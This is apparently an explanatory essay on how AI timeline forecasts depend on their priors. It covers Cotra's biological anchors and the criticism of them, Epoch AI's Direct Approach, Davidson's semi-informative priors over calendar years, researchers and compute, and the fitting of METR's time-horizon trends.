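Cotra also lowered the probability of compute requirements that companies could already have met. In 2019 DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million. If a slightly larger run could have produced transformative AI, she argued, some company would have paid for it. So she set the probability of requirements below 10^23 FLOP to about zero, reduced it by less and less between 10^23 and 10^27, and made no reduction above 10^27. She then rescaled each distribution so that its probabilities summed to one.

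This is a Bayesian update whose likelihood is based partly on an economic argument. By 2020, nobody had tried a run of 10^26 FLOP, and Cotra inferred from companies' behaviour that such a run probably wouldn't have worked. Anyone who thinks companies were slow to see the potential of AI should cut less.

The evidence should also change the weights when there are several anchors. If an anchor has weight w and keeps a share s of its probability after the cut, its new weight is w × s divided by the total of w × s over all the anchors. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, 10% of the short-horizon distribution and under 5% of each of the others. By this rule, the lifetime anchor's final weight of 5% corresponds to about 7% before the update. Cotra took the lost probability into account when she chose the weights, but didn't apply the rule mechanically.

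The resulting distribution is very wide, with meaningful probability from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Combined with her projections of affordable compute, it gave a median date of about 2052.

### What moving the weights does

A smaller mixture of only the three neural-network anchors makes the effect of the weights easier to see. Each anchor gets a lognormal distribution with Cotra's median for that anchor and a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. The median of the mixture is the value with half of the weighted probability below it, which isn't the same as the weighted average of the three medians.

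The table shows this for five sets of weights. The last two columns convert the change into years, first using the growth rate that Cotra expected for effective compute (3.6-fold a year), then using the rate that followed (10.7-fold a year).

| Weights: short, medium, long | Median (FLOP) | Shift in date at 3.6-fold | Shift in date at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 10^31 | 5.8 years earlier | 3.1 years earlier |
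| 60%, 30%, 10% | 10^32.6 | 2.9 years earlier | 1.6 years earlier |
| 31%, 46%, 23% (Cotra's proportions) | 10^34.2 | – | – |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 10^36.4 | 4.0 years later | 2.2 years later |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 10^38 | 6.8 years later | 3.7 years later |

Swapping the weights on the short and long horizons, from 60% and 10% to 10% and 60%, moves the median by almost 4 OOMs. This matters most to a forecaster who expects growth to slow down. At the faster growth rate, 4 OOMs of growth takes less than four years, but it would take 32 years if spending stopped growing, algorithms stopped improving, and only the price of hardware kept halving every 2.5 years.

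Putting all the weight on the medium horizon gives 10^34.5, close to the result with Cotra's proportions, because the short and long horizons shift the result in opposite directions. Astral Codex Ten found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor in her full model also barely changes the forecast. Cotra's weights happen to balance around the middle, and less balanced weights could still change the forecast.

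The width of each distribution also affects how sensitive the median is to the weights. Suppose a forecaster uses only the lifetime and evolution anchors, centred on 10^28 and 10^41. With a standard deviation of 2 OOMs each, moving the lifetime anchor's weight from 55% to 45% raises the median by more than 7 OOMs, because the gap between the two distributions contains almost no probability. With a standard deviation of 5 OOMs, the same change raises it by 2.3 OOMs. Cotra's wide distributions therefore make her median less sensitive to the weights than narrow ones would.

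### Barnett's criticism

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett argued that Cotra had been careful about uncertainty only in the compute requirement. For the price of computation, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend, her model used point estimates rather than distributions, although she had spent little time on these numbers and had called them much more tentative than her anchors. The final distribution over dates did not reflect that uncertainty, so Barnett considered it too narrow.

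He also thought the hardware forecast was too optimistic. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years. A recent analysis by Median Group put the halving time over the previous decade at about 3.5 years. Over 50 years, the first rate makes computation a million times cheaper and the second about 20,000 times, a difference of 1.7 OOMs.

Cotra had defended her number by arguing that the recent slowdown probably did reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing, but that faster growth had lasted much longer and survived changes in technology. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a big improvement on the previous model. Barnett found both arguments for faster growth weak, and gave about a 20% chance that the trend would speed up and stay fast. His two corrections made the forecast wider and later. Before 2020 he had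 thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report didn't change that estimate much.

A commenter replied that Barnett's first point should make people *more* confident in early dates, because added uncertainty thickens both tails. For example, suppose the requirement is about 10 OOMs above what developers can afford, with a standard deviation of 3, and effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year. TAI then has a 5% chance of arriving within 10 years and almost no chance of taking more than 40. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 1 OOM a year, the median stays at about 20 years, but the chance of arrival within 10 years rises to 18% and the chance of TAI taking more than 40 years rises to 17%.

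The same commenter wondered whether the general price of computation was the right measure, since specialised chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic could make AI training cheaper faster than computation in general. Another commenter gave Barnett some support, pointing out that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost the world's annual output by about 2080.

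Later data put the hardware trend between the two positions. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price-performance of leading graphics chips improves by 0.1 OOMs a year, or a doubling every three years. The error in algorithmic progress was much larger. Cotra adjusted a result from image recognition downward and assumed gains of about 30% a year, but Astral Codex Ten puts the actual rate at 200%.

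So Barnett was right that the point estimates made the model overconfident, and the commenter was right about which tail would matter. A distribution over algorithmic progress wide enough to include 200% would have put much more probability on the 2030s.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI developed another way to get a distribution over the requirement, the Direct Approach, which doesn't use biology at all. It is the method behind the interactive forecast at the start of this report, and Epoch AI built it on a scaling law fitted to language models:

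L = E + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

L is the model's average prediction error per token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error a perfect model would still make, because text is not fully predictable.

The difference L − E measures how far the model's writing is from the human writing it imitates. A perfect judge gathers evidence at that rate with every token, and so needs about ln(10)/(L − E) tokens to be sure at odds of 10 to 1 that a machine wrote the text. If a human judge needs s times as many tokens, a model that has to pass as human for k tokens must satisfy

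L − E = 2.3 s/k.

Epoch AI's internal poll gave medians of about 21,000 for k and 53 for s, so L − E has to fall to about 0.006. Training takes roughly 6ND FLOP, and reaching that value with the least compute takes about 10^15 parameters (N) and 2×10^18 tokens (D). The total is about 10^34 FLOP, which happens to be close to Cotra's medium-horizon median.

The curve comes from real training runs, but the estimated compute requirement is extremely sensitive to the poll. Because the exponents are small, a tenfold change in either k or s changes the requirement by 6.5 OOMs. The poll's 80% interval for k covers a factor of about 100, so k alone contributes 13 OOMs of uncertainty, which is as wide as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors.

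Epoch AI describes the result as a *soft upper bound*. Imitating human experts in enough detail to fool a judge should be sufficient for transformative AI, but developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few OOMs too high if models of the current kind remained dominant. To correct for this, it reduced the distance from 10^25, measured in OOMs, to five-sevenths of its original size, which lowers a requirement of 10^34 to about 10^31.4.

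The forecaster updated on the failed runs of around 10^25 FLOP before applying the shrinkage. With the crude likelihood of 0 or 1, the forecaster truncates the prior by deleting all the probability below 10^25, then renormalises it by dividing what is left by its total. If 15% of the prior lay below 10^25, every remaining probability is multiplied by 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

Epoch AI used a smoother version, in which transformative AI arrives at random, but sooner on average when developers use more compute. If the requirement is R, the yearly chance of success at compute C is roughly proportional to (C/R)^0.3, scaled so that developers working at R would expect to wait one year. Epoch AI then applied this model to a simplified history of eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25, all without success. The likelihood of this history is about 0.2% if R is 10^23, 22% if it is 10^25,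 68% if it is 10^27 and 95% if it is 10^30. A requirement just below the largest run loses most of its probability but not all of it, which makes sense because one failure might be due to bad luck or a poor design.

The interactive model also draws spending, hardware and algorithmic progress from distributions, as Barnett had wanted Cotra's model to do. Its 80% interval for the baseline rate of algorithmic progress is 0.24 to 0.78 OOMs a year. The actual rate of 200% a year, or 0.48 OOMs, is well inside that interval.

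### Borrowed weights

Cotra presented her report as a work in progress and published a spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own numbers, but many kept hers. For example, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaced her growth inputs with tournament forecasts but kept her requirement distribution.

Some people in AI safety complained that funders had come to treat Cotra's weights as a justified default, when the weights were an arbitrary choice that people should revise with new evidence. One critic guessed that most safety researchers would put the compute requirement for AGI between 10^29 and 10^33 FLOP. The critic also guessed, while admitting that this picture of funders was crude, that funders expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the typical safety researcher did. Others answered that people who expect AI soon are more likely to go into AI safety,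 so funders have some reason to discount their estimates. One participant in the discussion, who had spent months with Cotra's spreadsheet, said their disagreement with her about dates came more from the requirement distribution than from any other input.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called this the best available method for making a "best guess estimate" of transformative AI timelines. He also noted that a couple of its high-level points rested on fewer estimates and assumptions than the method as a whole. One was that if models kept growing at the projected rates, developers would probably be able to afford even the compute implied by the long-horizon and evolution anchors this century.

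That argument avoids the dispute over weights because it needs only the high anchors, but it relies on the growth rates, as Barnett objected. Under the conservative assumptions in Cotra's own sensitivity analysis, developers don't get very close to affording the evolution anchor by 2100.

The complaint seems fair to me as a criticism of how people used the report, but not of Cotra, who was open about where the weights came from.

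### The anchors in 2026

Cotra's figures from 2020 and Epoch AI's from 2023 are out of date, because the largest training runs, such as Grok 4's, have passed 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's requirements assume 2020 algorithms, so Grok 4's compute has to be adjusted for five years of algorithmic progress before the two are compared. At about threefold progress a year, Grok 4 is equivalent to a run of about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is already above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor.

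Truncating the three-anchor mixture at 10^29 removes 9% of its probability. The short horizon's weight falls from 31% to 25%, the medium horizon's rises from 46% to 49%, and the long horizon's rises from 23% to 25%. The median moves from 10^34.2 to 10^34.7. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would cover the 5.7 orders of magnitude from 10^29 to the new median in about five and a half years. The forecast date has changed far more because of faster growth than because the failed runs raised the requirement.

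Astral Codex Ten argues that newer evidence also rules out the short-horizon anchor, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing share of those that take hours. This comparison is doubtful because METR's time horizons measure the length of task a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon length measures how much experience goes into one training data point. She gave the short-horizon anchor a 20% weight partly because skills learned over seconds might transfer to much longer tasks, and models trained largely to predict the next token now complete tasks that take people hours.

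The AI Futures Project no longer uses anchors. Its December 2025 update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, still uses effective compute but sets the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons. No such series existed in 2020. The group chose this method because it considers benchmark performance better evidence than comparisons with the brain, though it acknowledges that benchmark trends sometimes break and that benchmarks are only a proxy for real-world ability.

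The group calls the track record of the older method, which bases compute forecasts on the brain, surprisingly good. It points to Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. The new method still requires judgement, because the forecaster has to guess how long a time horizon an AI would need before it could take over all of a company's coding.

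## Priors on the chance of success per year or per unit of research

In his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson put the prior on the chance that a given amount of research succeeds, so he didn't have to estimate how much compute AGI requires. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Each year this person learns how much research and computing went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should assign, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

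In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI.

### From Laplace's rule to a beta prior

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it rose on each of the past N days. With a uniform prior on the daily chance of sunrise, the probability is (N + 1)/(N + 2). The uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary earlier observations, one success and one failure, so the formula is the share of successes among all the observations, real and imaginary.

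For AGI the real observations are all failures, so after n of them the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, which gives 1/66, or 1.5%, for 2021. To get the chance by 2036, multiply the chances of failing in each of the next 16 years:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81.

That is about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejected this figure because the same prior gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. These probabilities also depend on the length of a trial. With monthly trials, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%, because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance however short it is.

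His solution was to let the forecaster choose the imaginary observations. Suppose there are v virtual successes and w virtual failures. Before any real trial, the chance of success is f = v/(v + w), which Davidson calls the first-trial probability. After n real failures it is v/(v + w + n). Since v + w equals v/f, dividing top and bottom by v gives

chance on the next trial = 1/(1/f + n/v).

A beta prior on p with parameters v and w gives exactly this result. Laplace's rule is the special case where v and w are both 1, so f is 1/2.

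When v is 1, the terms cancel for any f just as they did above, and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(1/f − 1 + n + m).

After 64 years of failure, Laplace's f of 1/2 gives a 16/81 (20%) chance of success within the next 16 years. Davidson's preferred f of 1/300 gives 16/379 (4.2%).

### What the inputs do

The forecaster has to choose f, v, the date from which failures count, and what a trial is.

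The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, gives an example in which f is 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance on the next trial falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. A high v suits a project that closely resembles many earlier ones, because the forecaster can then be confident about p from the start. Davidson didn't think AGI was such a project. He also found very low values unreasonable, because if v were 0.1, 50 failed years would cut the chance from 1/100 to 1/600, even though 50 failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

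The start date is the point after which failure counts as evidence. Davidson mostly used 1956, but he also tried 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy a computer as powerful as a human brain. Someone could instead argue for starting at 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. If every year since then counted equally, the chance of success by 2036 would be about 0.2%, almost regardless of f. But technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so Davidson gave those years less weight, scaling them by population, economic growth or technological progress. The result was 139 to 220 trials before 1956 and a forecast of 1% to 7%.

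The table shows these effects with calendar years as trials. Unless the column heading gives another value, v is 1 and the count starts in 1956.

| f | AGI in the first 100 years | AGI by 2036 | By 2036, v = ½ | By 2036, start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 11% | 43% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 8.0% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 6.4% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
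| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

In the bottom two rows, v and the start date hardly matter. They determine how much the failures lower the estimate, and a forecaster who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 64 years without it. At f = 1/300, the chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), where 300 comes from the prior and 64 is the number of years of AI research through 2020.

This is why Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. A forecast of 1% or 2% by 2036 must come mainly from choosing a low f before counting any failures.

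### Choosing f from reference classes

It's hard to have an opinion about the chance of AGI in 1957, but easier to have one about a century of work. If c is the chance of success within the first m years and v is 1, then

1/f = 1 + m(1 − c)/c.

A 25% chance in the first 100 years therefore gives an f of about 1/300, and a 50% chance in the first 50 years gives about 1/50. Choosing f this way also fixes the problem with monthly trials, because a shorter trial gets a smaller f.

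To choose c, Davidson looked at reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. The one he found most informative consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he treated 1/50 as optimistic and 1/300 as conservative.

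Davidson's other comparisons were weaker. He assumed that history contains two developments that changed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests an f below 1/130. He also considered about ten transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. If each had an f above 1/100, we should expect implausibly many of them to arrive within a decade. He also looked at mathematics, where a given notable open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. This comparison has the best data, but he considered it the least informative because proving a theorem is so unlike building AGI.

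Davidson combined these figures by judgement and settled on a range for f of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. Coefficient Giving published the estimate with many caveats. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Tripling f to 1/100 doubles the forecast for 2036 to 8.9%, and dividing it by three cuts the forecast to 1.6%.

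The method is also partly circular. Davidson sometimes adjusted the inputs because the resulting forecast looked unreasonable, so his views about the date of AGI helped to set the prior. He also acknowledges that knowing AGI hadn't arrived may have influenced his range for f. If it did, the method counts some of the failures twice.

### Counting researchers or compute as trials

Defining a trial as a calendar year ignores how many people are working on AI. Davidson therefore tried a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in all the research done on AI so far, measured in researcher-years. Under this definition, each doubling of total research has the same prior chance of success, which suits someone who doesn't know the scale of the effort needed.

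He assumed that his calendar-year f was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research had grown at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers. A year of 11% growth contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a year of 4.3% growth. The 64 years up to 2020 therefore count as about 159 years of 4.3% growth, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The formula then gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

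So faster growth roughly doubles the forecast rather than multiplying it by 2.5, because faster growth means more failed trials in the past as well as more trials in the future.

In the third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. Davidson used data from image recognition to convert between compute and research. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score 44-fold, or about 5.5 halvings, while total AI research roughly doubled. He therefore counted five doublings of compute as equal to one doubling of research, which makes a tenfold increase in compute equivalent to about 11 ordinary years.

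He expected compute to grow by 3.3 orders of magnitude from 2020 to 2036 if the largest run cost $100 million, and by 6.3 if it cost $100 billion. The forecast is 7% in the first case and 13% in the second.

Davidson's central figure for compute trials was higher, at 15%, because he averaged this method with others that base compute requirements on biology. In one of them, trials start at 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain for about two weeks, and the chance of AGI by 10^41 FLOP, the compute used by evolution, is 50%. GPT-3 used only 2.5 orders of magnitude more compute than that starting point, so few failed trials had lowered the estimate by 2020, and the forecast for 2036 is 13% to 22%.

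### The combined estimate

Davidson then gave each version a weight, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and updated the weights using the failures up to 2020. He used the same rule as for weights on several anchors, so versions that made early AGI more likely lost weight.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| f for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
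| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He set the weights by intuition. He considered the low and high cases quite extreme because each one shifts several separate inputs in the same direction.

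The first-trial probability, f, contributes most to the low estimate, but a high f alone does not produce the high estimate. With f at 1/100, counting calendar years from 1956 gives 9%. Starting in 2000 raises this to 12%, and also accounting for rapid growth in researchers raises it to 25%. A late start matters more when trials are defined by researchers or compute because it removes more failures. The figures for 2100 also depend on crude forecasts of spending and research after 2036.

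Reconstructing the central estimate of 8% from its inputs shows that the version based on the compute of evolution supplies nearly 40% of the final probability for 2036, though it has only 15% of the initial weight. Without it, the central estimate would be about 5.5%. Davidson said that using biological estimates departed somewhat from the spirit of a report that was supposed to ignore compute requirements, but he included them because they gave broadly similar results. They still account for a good part of the difference between the 8% and the 4.2% he got from calendar years.

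When a forecaster gives some weight to AGI being impossible, a higher f can produce a slightly lower forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses calendar years with f at 1/10. With such a high f, 64 failures would be very unlikely if AGI were possible, so the probability that it is impossible rises to 67%, and the forecast for 2036 is only 5.9%. With f at 1/100, the forecast is 6.3%.

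### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

One objection is that AI research isn't a series of separate attempts at AGI. Researchers build on earlier work, and nobody in 1957 could have reached AGI within a year, even with luck. Yet the calendar-year version makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI to arrive.

The formula suggests that the choice of "first" trial is mostly bookkeeping, because for a given v only the sum 1/f + n/v affects the forecast. With v = 1, a forecaster who starts in 1956 with f at 1/300 and counts 64 failures will make the same predictions from 2020 on as one who starts in 2020 with f at 1/364 and counts none. The forecaster needs a yearly chance for the present, and 1956 is a convenient place to start working it out.

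Davidson similarly argued that the trials needn't be literally real, since the method amounts to choosing a long-tailed distribution over the total effort that AGI requires. He thought other reasonable distributions would change the forecast by less than a factor of two if they were based on the same views about difficulty, failure and growth.

He tested this with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own beta prior, which makes early success very unlikely. When he kept the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with 100. It rose because some of the probability removed from the early decades shifts to the years between 2020 and 2036.

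This result depends on not knowing how many of the achievements remained in 2020. Under Laplace's prior, the chance of success by 2036 would be 20% if one remained, but 0.8% (20% cubed) if three independent ones remained. So the reply works only for a forecaster who ignores how far the field has come, which is the subject of the other main objection.

### Five more failures

The method doesn't account for what AI systems can do. Davidson agreed and said this was deliberate, because people could update the result afterwards on the state of the technology, expert surveys or models like Cotra's. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term forecasts too high, because AI systems were still far from AGI. He calculated that the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% for readers who were sure that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025.

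AGI didn't arrive by the end of 2025, so the calendar-year version now has 69 failures. With f at 1/300, the yearly chance has fallen from 1/364 to 1/369. The forecast chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because 11 years remain instead of 16. A forecast for the next 16 years would still be 4.2%.

Trials have accumulated much faster in the compute version. Davidson's low forecast for 2036 comes to about 6.5×10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 came close to that in 2025. But under his five-to-one exchange rate, the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute produces AGI has fallen only from 2.2% to 2.0%.

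Over the same five years, AI went from GPT-3 to models that complete tasks that take people hours, and forecasters who look at capabilities have mostly moved their dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median date in the calendar-year version can only move later, by two years for every year without success. With f at 1/300, it went from 2383 at the end of 2020 to 2393 at the end of 2025.

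I think this makes the calendar-year figure a poor forecast today, though it can still serve as the prior that Davidson meant it to be. Suppose someone judges that the progress since 2020 was 20 times more likely if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't. That evidence raises the 2.9% to 37%. If f is 1/100, the prior is 6.1% and the same evidence raises it to 57%. The choice of f still matters, but the forecast now depends at least as much on the factor of 20, which the trials provide no evidence about.

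## Priors on the shape of a trend

Forecasters who want to update on what AI systems can do often use time horizons from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. To project these horizons forward, a forecaster has to choose a curve, and that choice works as a prior.

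### From test results to a trend line

METR's method has two stages. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and ran each AI system about eight times on each task. For each system, they then fitted a logistic curve to the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that controls how fast the probability of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the slope. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. Those two horizons imply a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts success on 81% of one-hour tasks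 and 37% of 30-hour tasks.

In the second stage, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithms of the horizons against release dates and drew a straight line through them. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth. Horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

If the number of doublings is written as a + bx + cx², where x is time in years, METR's line sets c to exactly zero, which is a prior with all its probability on zero. If c were really 0.3 and the data covered three years, the best straight line would miss the true curve by at most 0.45 doublings over that period, or a factor of 1.4. METR's error bars have typically been a factor of two in each direction, so nobody would notice the miss. But four and a half years after the last measurement, the true horizon would be about 1,500 times what the line predicts.

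Kwa and colleagues kept the line because they thought extra parameters would probably fit noise. They had only 12 frontier models, and the exponential already explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizons. This is a good argument for summarising the data with a line, but a weaker one for extending the line by many doublings, because a curvature too small to detect can still dominate the forecast.

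The same paper gives a reason to expect the trend to curve eventually. If an AGI could succeed at least 50% of the time on every task human experts can do, its 50% horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so by this argument horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if AGI arrives. The argument doesn't establish when the trend would start to bend.

### Four shapes and one record

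Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, tested how well the data can separate different trend shapes. Moss used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI systems and the questions are METR's tasks. In the model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it, plus a random amount for each task, because two one-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty.

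Moss then let ability depend on release date in four ways. A linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic trend means faster-than-exponential growth. A power law can curve upward or downward, and the saturating shape is an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, and their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about 6 points. The table gives the mean date at which each shape reaches each of two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals. The 125-year horizon is a candidate for the horizon that an Automated Coder needs in the AI Futures Project's model.

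| Shape of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

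The linear and quadratic shapes give dates ten months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. As with the curves in *GATE*, the data don't change the forecaster's prior odds between shapes that fit equally well. If we treat the intervals roughly as bell curves, the quadratic shape gives a little over an 80% chance of a 125-year horizon before 2031, and the linear shape gives about 1%. A forecaster who splits the probability evenly between the two shapes should therefore say just over 40%, while one who gives the linear shape 90% should say about 9%.

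The choice of curve family can affect even which trends the data appear to rule out. Moss found no support for slower-than-exponential growth within the power-law family, but the saturating curve, which does slow down, fitted about as well as the other shapes.

Moss also tried a model with a finite-time singularity, in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, because the likelihood was nearly the same for every date to which the prior gave substantial probability. Any forecast from this model would therefore repeat the forecaster's prior assumptions.

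He noted that he hadn't done a prior sensitivity analysis, which would mean refitting the models with different priors on their parameters. He didn't expect the choice of prior to matter much because there was a lot of data. That seems right for the doubling time under the linear shape. The estimate is 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), and hundreds of task results constrain it. But he was clearly wrong about the singularity date, as his own result shows. The prior's effect on the quadratic's curvature is somewhere in between, and a second fit with a different prior would have been worth running.

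A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the other shapes probably wouldn't fit the early years. He guessed that a linear shape or a slightly faster power law would fit best. Moss then refitted the models to all the data he could get, and their scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. The older systems put a kink in the record that no smooth curve captures well. Moss thought it was probably better to leave them out, which is a judgement about whether the forces behind the early trend still apply.

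Most of the replies concerned METR's 80% horizons, which Moss had said were about ten times too long. He argued that METR's estimates describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length, and that the success rate on a random task of that length would be lower because some tasks are unusually hard. The METR researcher answered that the logistic fit already reflects this spread, because it uses every task of a given length. Moss agreed that he had misdescribed the method.

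A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model had treated errors in the recorded task lengths as real differences in difficulty, since researchers had only guessed the lengths of many tasks. Moss replied that modeling those errors with the public data would give "very prior-driven" results, and he thought this was already true of 80% horizons.

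The disagreement changes the forecast dates less than its size suggests. Moss put the effect at no more than about a year, although in his linear model the date for a one-month horizon at 80% success moves by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. The choice of trend shape moves the date for a 125-year horizon by more than that.

### A prior hidden in the measurements

The horizons themselves also depended on a prior, one that METR had included by mistake. In March 2026 METR published a review of its modelling choices by Alexander Barry, which explains an error it had corrected on 3 March. The software had not been choosing the h and β that made the results most probable. It had been maximising

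C × (log-likelihood) − β²,

with C set to 10. The second term penalises steep slopes. Dividing by C doesn't change which values win, so this is the same as maximising log-likelihood − β²/C.

Suppose β has a bell-curve prior centred on zero with variance s². The logarithm of this prior is −β²/(2s²) plus a constant. Adding it to the log-likelihood gives the logarithm of the posterior, so the posterior peaks where log-likelihood − β²/(2s²) is greatest. This matches the penalised expression when s² = C/2. METR's penalty was therefore equivalent to a bell-curve prior on the slope with mean zero and variance 5 in the units of the formula. The horizon h had no penalty, which amounts to a flat prior on log h. The corrected code keeps the penalty but sets C to 100,000, which makes the prior on the slope practically flat.

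The prior pulled the slope of every curve toward zero, where an AI system would be as likely to finish a 30-hour task as a 30-second one. A strong system succeeds on most of the tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve that still fits those successes crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the prior cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For weak systems, the prior had tended to shorten the horizon.

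Barry thought a prior that pulls slopes towards zero was poorly motivated, but that one that pulls them towards the average slope might make sense. He tested this by leaving out whole families of similar tasks and predicting the results on them. The predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, up to the limit where every system has the same slope. He could compare priors on the slope this way because there were plenty of left-out tasks to predict. A trend can't be checked against the years after 2026 in the same way, because that data doesn't exist yet.

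The review also tried other success curves, including ones with thicker tails and ones with no fixed formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The logistic curve was very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The horizon fell because the curve no longer had to fit failures on short tasks, so it could drop more steeply.

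METR nevertheless considers the choice of tasks more important than the choice of curve. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and uncertainty about which tasks it contains often gives error bars of a factor of two in each direction. For instance, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had scored highly on a handful of those tasks that were machine-learning problems.

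If horizons double every 4.3 months, cutting every system's horizon by 20% delays a forecast by about six weeks, and halving every horizon delays it by 4.3 months. These shifts are small. Errors that affect only the newest systems are more serious, because the last few points have the most influence on whether a fitted curve bends.

### Do equal steps in hours mean equal steps in difficulty?

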